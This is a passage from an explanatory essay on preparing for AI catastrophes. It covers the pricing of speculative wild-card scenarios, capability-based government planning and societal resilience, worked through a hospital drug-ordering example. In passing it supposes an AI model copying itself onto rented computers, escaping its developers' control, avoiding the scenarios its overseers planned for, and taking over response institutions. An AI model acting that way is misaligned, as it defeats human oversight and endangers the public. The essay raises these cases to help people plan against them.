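| Both | | | $4 million |

Adding one imagined event doubles the expected loss. An analyst with a π of 0.25 would estimate $2.5 million on average, which is $1.5 million too low if the planners' estimate is right.

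The spread changes more. If every outage and recall costs exactly the amount in the table, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $4.5 million for outages alone and $32 million for outages and recalls together. A hospital group that had set aside enough for two or three outages would not have enough for a recall.

Carpenter and colleagues would keep writing new stories as long as the next one was worth more than it cost to write and price. They expect the benefits to be greatest in the early rounds, and smaller if casual analysts are getting better at noticing the same risks themselves.

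### Does the price mean anything?

The comparison with the unspeculative analyst is less informative than it looks because Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the speculative estimate, not the true risk. No imagined event can have a negative loss, so leaving one out always lowers the estimate, but the lower estimate isn't necessarily less accurate.

If the true chance of the misread recall is 0.04% a year, a tenth of the planners' estimate, the true expected loss is $2.2 million. The planners' $4 million is then too high by $1.8 million, while the figure based only on history is too low by $0.2 million. In general, if the loss estimate is right, adding an imagined event makes the expected loss less accurate whenever the estimated probability is more than twice the true one.

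This is a demanding standard for wild cards, whose odds can be uncertain by a factor of ten, as in Steinmüller's motorway example. Averaging over many cards doesn't solve the problem. If one event's probability is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, the overestimate adds far more to the total than the underestimate removes. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but they assume these average out to zero.

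They also assume that the person who imagines an event describes it in enough detail for others to price it. The terrorism exercise does so by specifying a place, a number of casualties and the extent of the damage. The misread recall might also qualify, since an underwriter could find out how many beds the hospitals have and how long their antibiotics last. A story in which an AI system escapes its developers' control usually omits what the system would do next, and most of the loss depends on that.

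Even in the terrorism exercise, the U.S. Department of the Treasury has left out liability claims in every year except 2020, because it is hard to project how people would sue after an attack. By one estimate, such claims made up 12% of the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They could matter more after an AI failure, when hospitals, vendors and the model's developer might all blame one another.

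Other assumptions fail for particular pathways. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophes can cluster, as when attackers reuse a new method or a power failure spreads to banks and railways. The worst years can therefore be worse than the model implies. The model also needs a finite average loss, but human extinction has no obvious price. If a team treated that loss as infinite, one extinction scenario would determine every decision, however improbable it was.

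The slow handover of decisions has a different problem because the estimation process is designed to leave out gradual changes, although the full model includes them along with sudden losses. An agency that followed the process exactly would omit this pathway because the loss does not occur on a single day.

Publishing the stories could increase some risks. Criminals might copy them, and an AI system with goals of its own might avoid the scenarios its overseers had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, though this makes it harder for outsiders to check the work.

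They write that the best way to find out whether dark speculation is useless is to try it. A fair trial would start with small AI failures, such as ordering errors in individual hospitals, because enough of these happen in a year to test the underwriters' estimates against a forecast based only on past incidents. If the underwriters did no better, there would be little reason to trust their figures for catastrophes.

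### Preparing without a forecast

Some researchers would rather plan without estimating probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises governments for ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The United Kingdom's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a very low estimated likelihood, which would rule out many wild cards.

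They instead ask what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need without knowing whether the chance of this happening is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

In the first of the method's three parts, the team builds a library of scenarios, choosing them for variety instead of likelihood. The team uses four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks) and three yes-or-no questions for each, such as whether anyone intends the outcome. This is meant to prevent lopsided lists. An earlier American list of emergency capabilities was skewed towards terrorism because twelve of the fifteen scenarios behind it were about terrorism.

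Next, the team rates each government capability against each scenario. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. Raters ask whether the scenario requires the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.

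Finally, the government chooses a rule for deciding which capabilities come first.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It helps, nothing can replace it, and the scenario threatens human survival |

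In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios, since coordination was useful in many crises but rarely enough to end one. Containing a system already in use came first, at 32%.

Loss of control was the hardest class to prepare for. In some of its scenarios, 12 of the pilot's 13 capabilities were indispensable at the same time, so a government that had most of them might still fail. In 62% of pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability but couldn't improvise it, compared with 36% for cyberattacks.

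These numbers illustrate the method and should not guide a budget. Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of their 65 capabilities, and had at most two ratings for each judgement. They say they treat the results as tentative.

The method also depends on a list of scenarios. Researchers already worry about its four classes, and the team preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms. The shared fault could fit only awkwardly, and the slow handover would probably be missing. A class with more scenarios also has more influence, so the result isn't neutral even though the scenarios aren't weighted by probability. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A wild card exercise could supply scenarios that call for a capability missing from the register.

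### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for preparing society to withstand harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, neither aligning the models nor restricting access to them will be enough. They favour many kinds of protection and call resilience the most neglected.

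Widely available AI models give more people the means to cause harm, in more ways than any team could list, but many of those ways would disrupt the same hospitals, banks and power grids. Preparing for a wild card's consequences can therefore help even if the card has the wrong cause, as RACE2050's card about a fall in travel did.

Resilience may also be easier to agree on than strict controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes the drawbacks of extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on what companies can release, and discusses ways to improve resilience without them. It also considers why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. One likely reason is that politicians win few votes when a disaster causes little damage.

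The hospital planners can use their invented figures to compare the two approaches. For the same money, they could set up a regional desk where pharmacists compare orders every morning and can overrule any agent, or add a second AI model. Suppose the desk would cut losses from both outages and misread recalls by 40%, while the second model would cut losses from misread recalls by 90% but not reduce losses from outages.

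| Yearly chance of a misread recall | Saved by the desk each year | Saved by the second model each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.4% | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| 4% | $8.8 million | $18 million |

The desk is useful whatever the chance of a recall, because it also helps with outages. The second model is the better choice only if that chance is above about 0.32% a year. The planners therefore need to judge only whether the chance is above or below that figure, without estimating it precisely. If they can't tell, they have a reason to start with the desk.

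### What a list of causes still adds

Preparing for consequences without considering their causes can go wrong. To prepare for any shortage, planners might store an extra month of antibiotics in each hospital. That would help after a factory fire, but in the misread recall the agents tell the pharmacies to lock up their stock, which would include the extra supply. The planners would discover this only by following a specific story. They can use a list of varied causes to check whether a backup would survive the events it is meant for.

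Some catastrophes would also leave nobody able to recover. If an AI system took control of the institutions that were supposed to respond, a recovery plan would be useless. It may also be useless after a slow handover, when people no longer have the influence to reverse it. Prevention is therefore essential for these pathways, and it requires some idea of how they would start.

Early warning also depends on causes. Mengesha and colleagues say what a government should be able to do, but deliberately leave open when it should invest in capabilities that only some futures require. Deciding when to invest requires indicators, which differ by pathway. For example, a rise in the share of orders that pass through one model is a sign of the misread recall but not of an engineered virus.

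Kapoor and colleagues emphasize resilience, but they also plan to monitor closely whether AI can automate AI research, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume it will. They are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research on their own. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The team will repeat the tests regularly with better models. If reviewers start to accept the papers, governments will have a reason to bring forward any preparations they had postponed because they expected slower progress.
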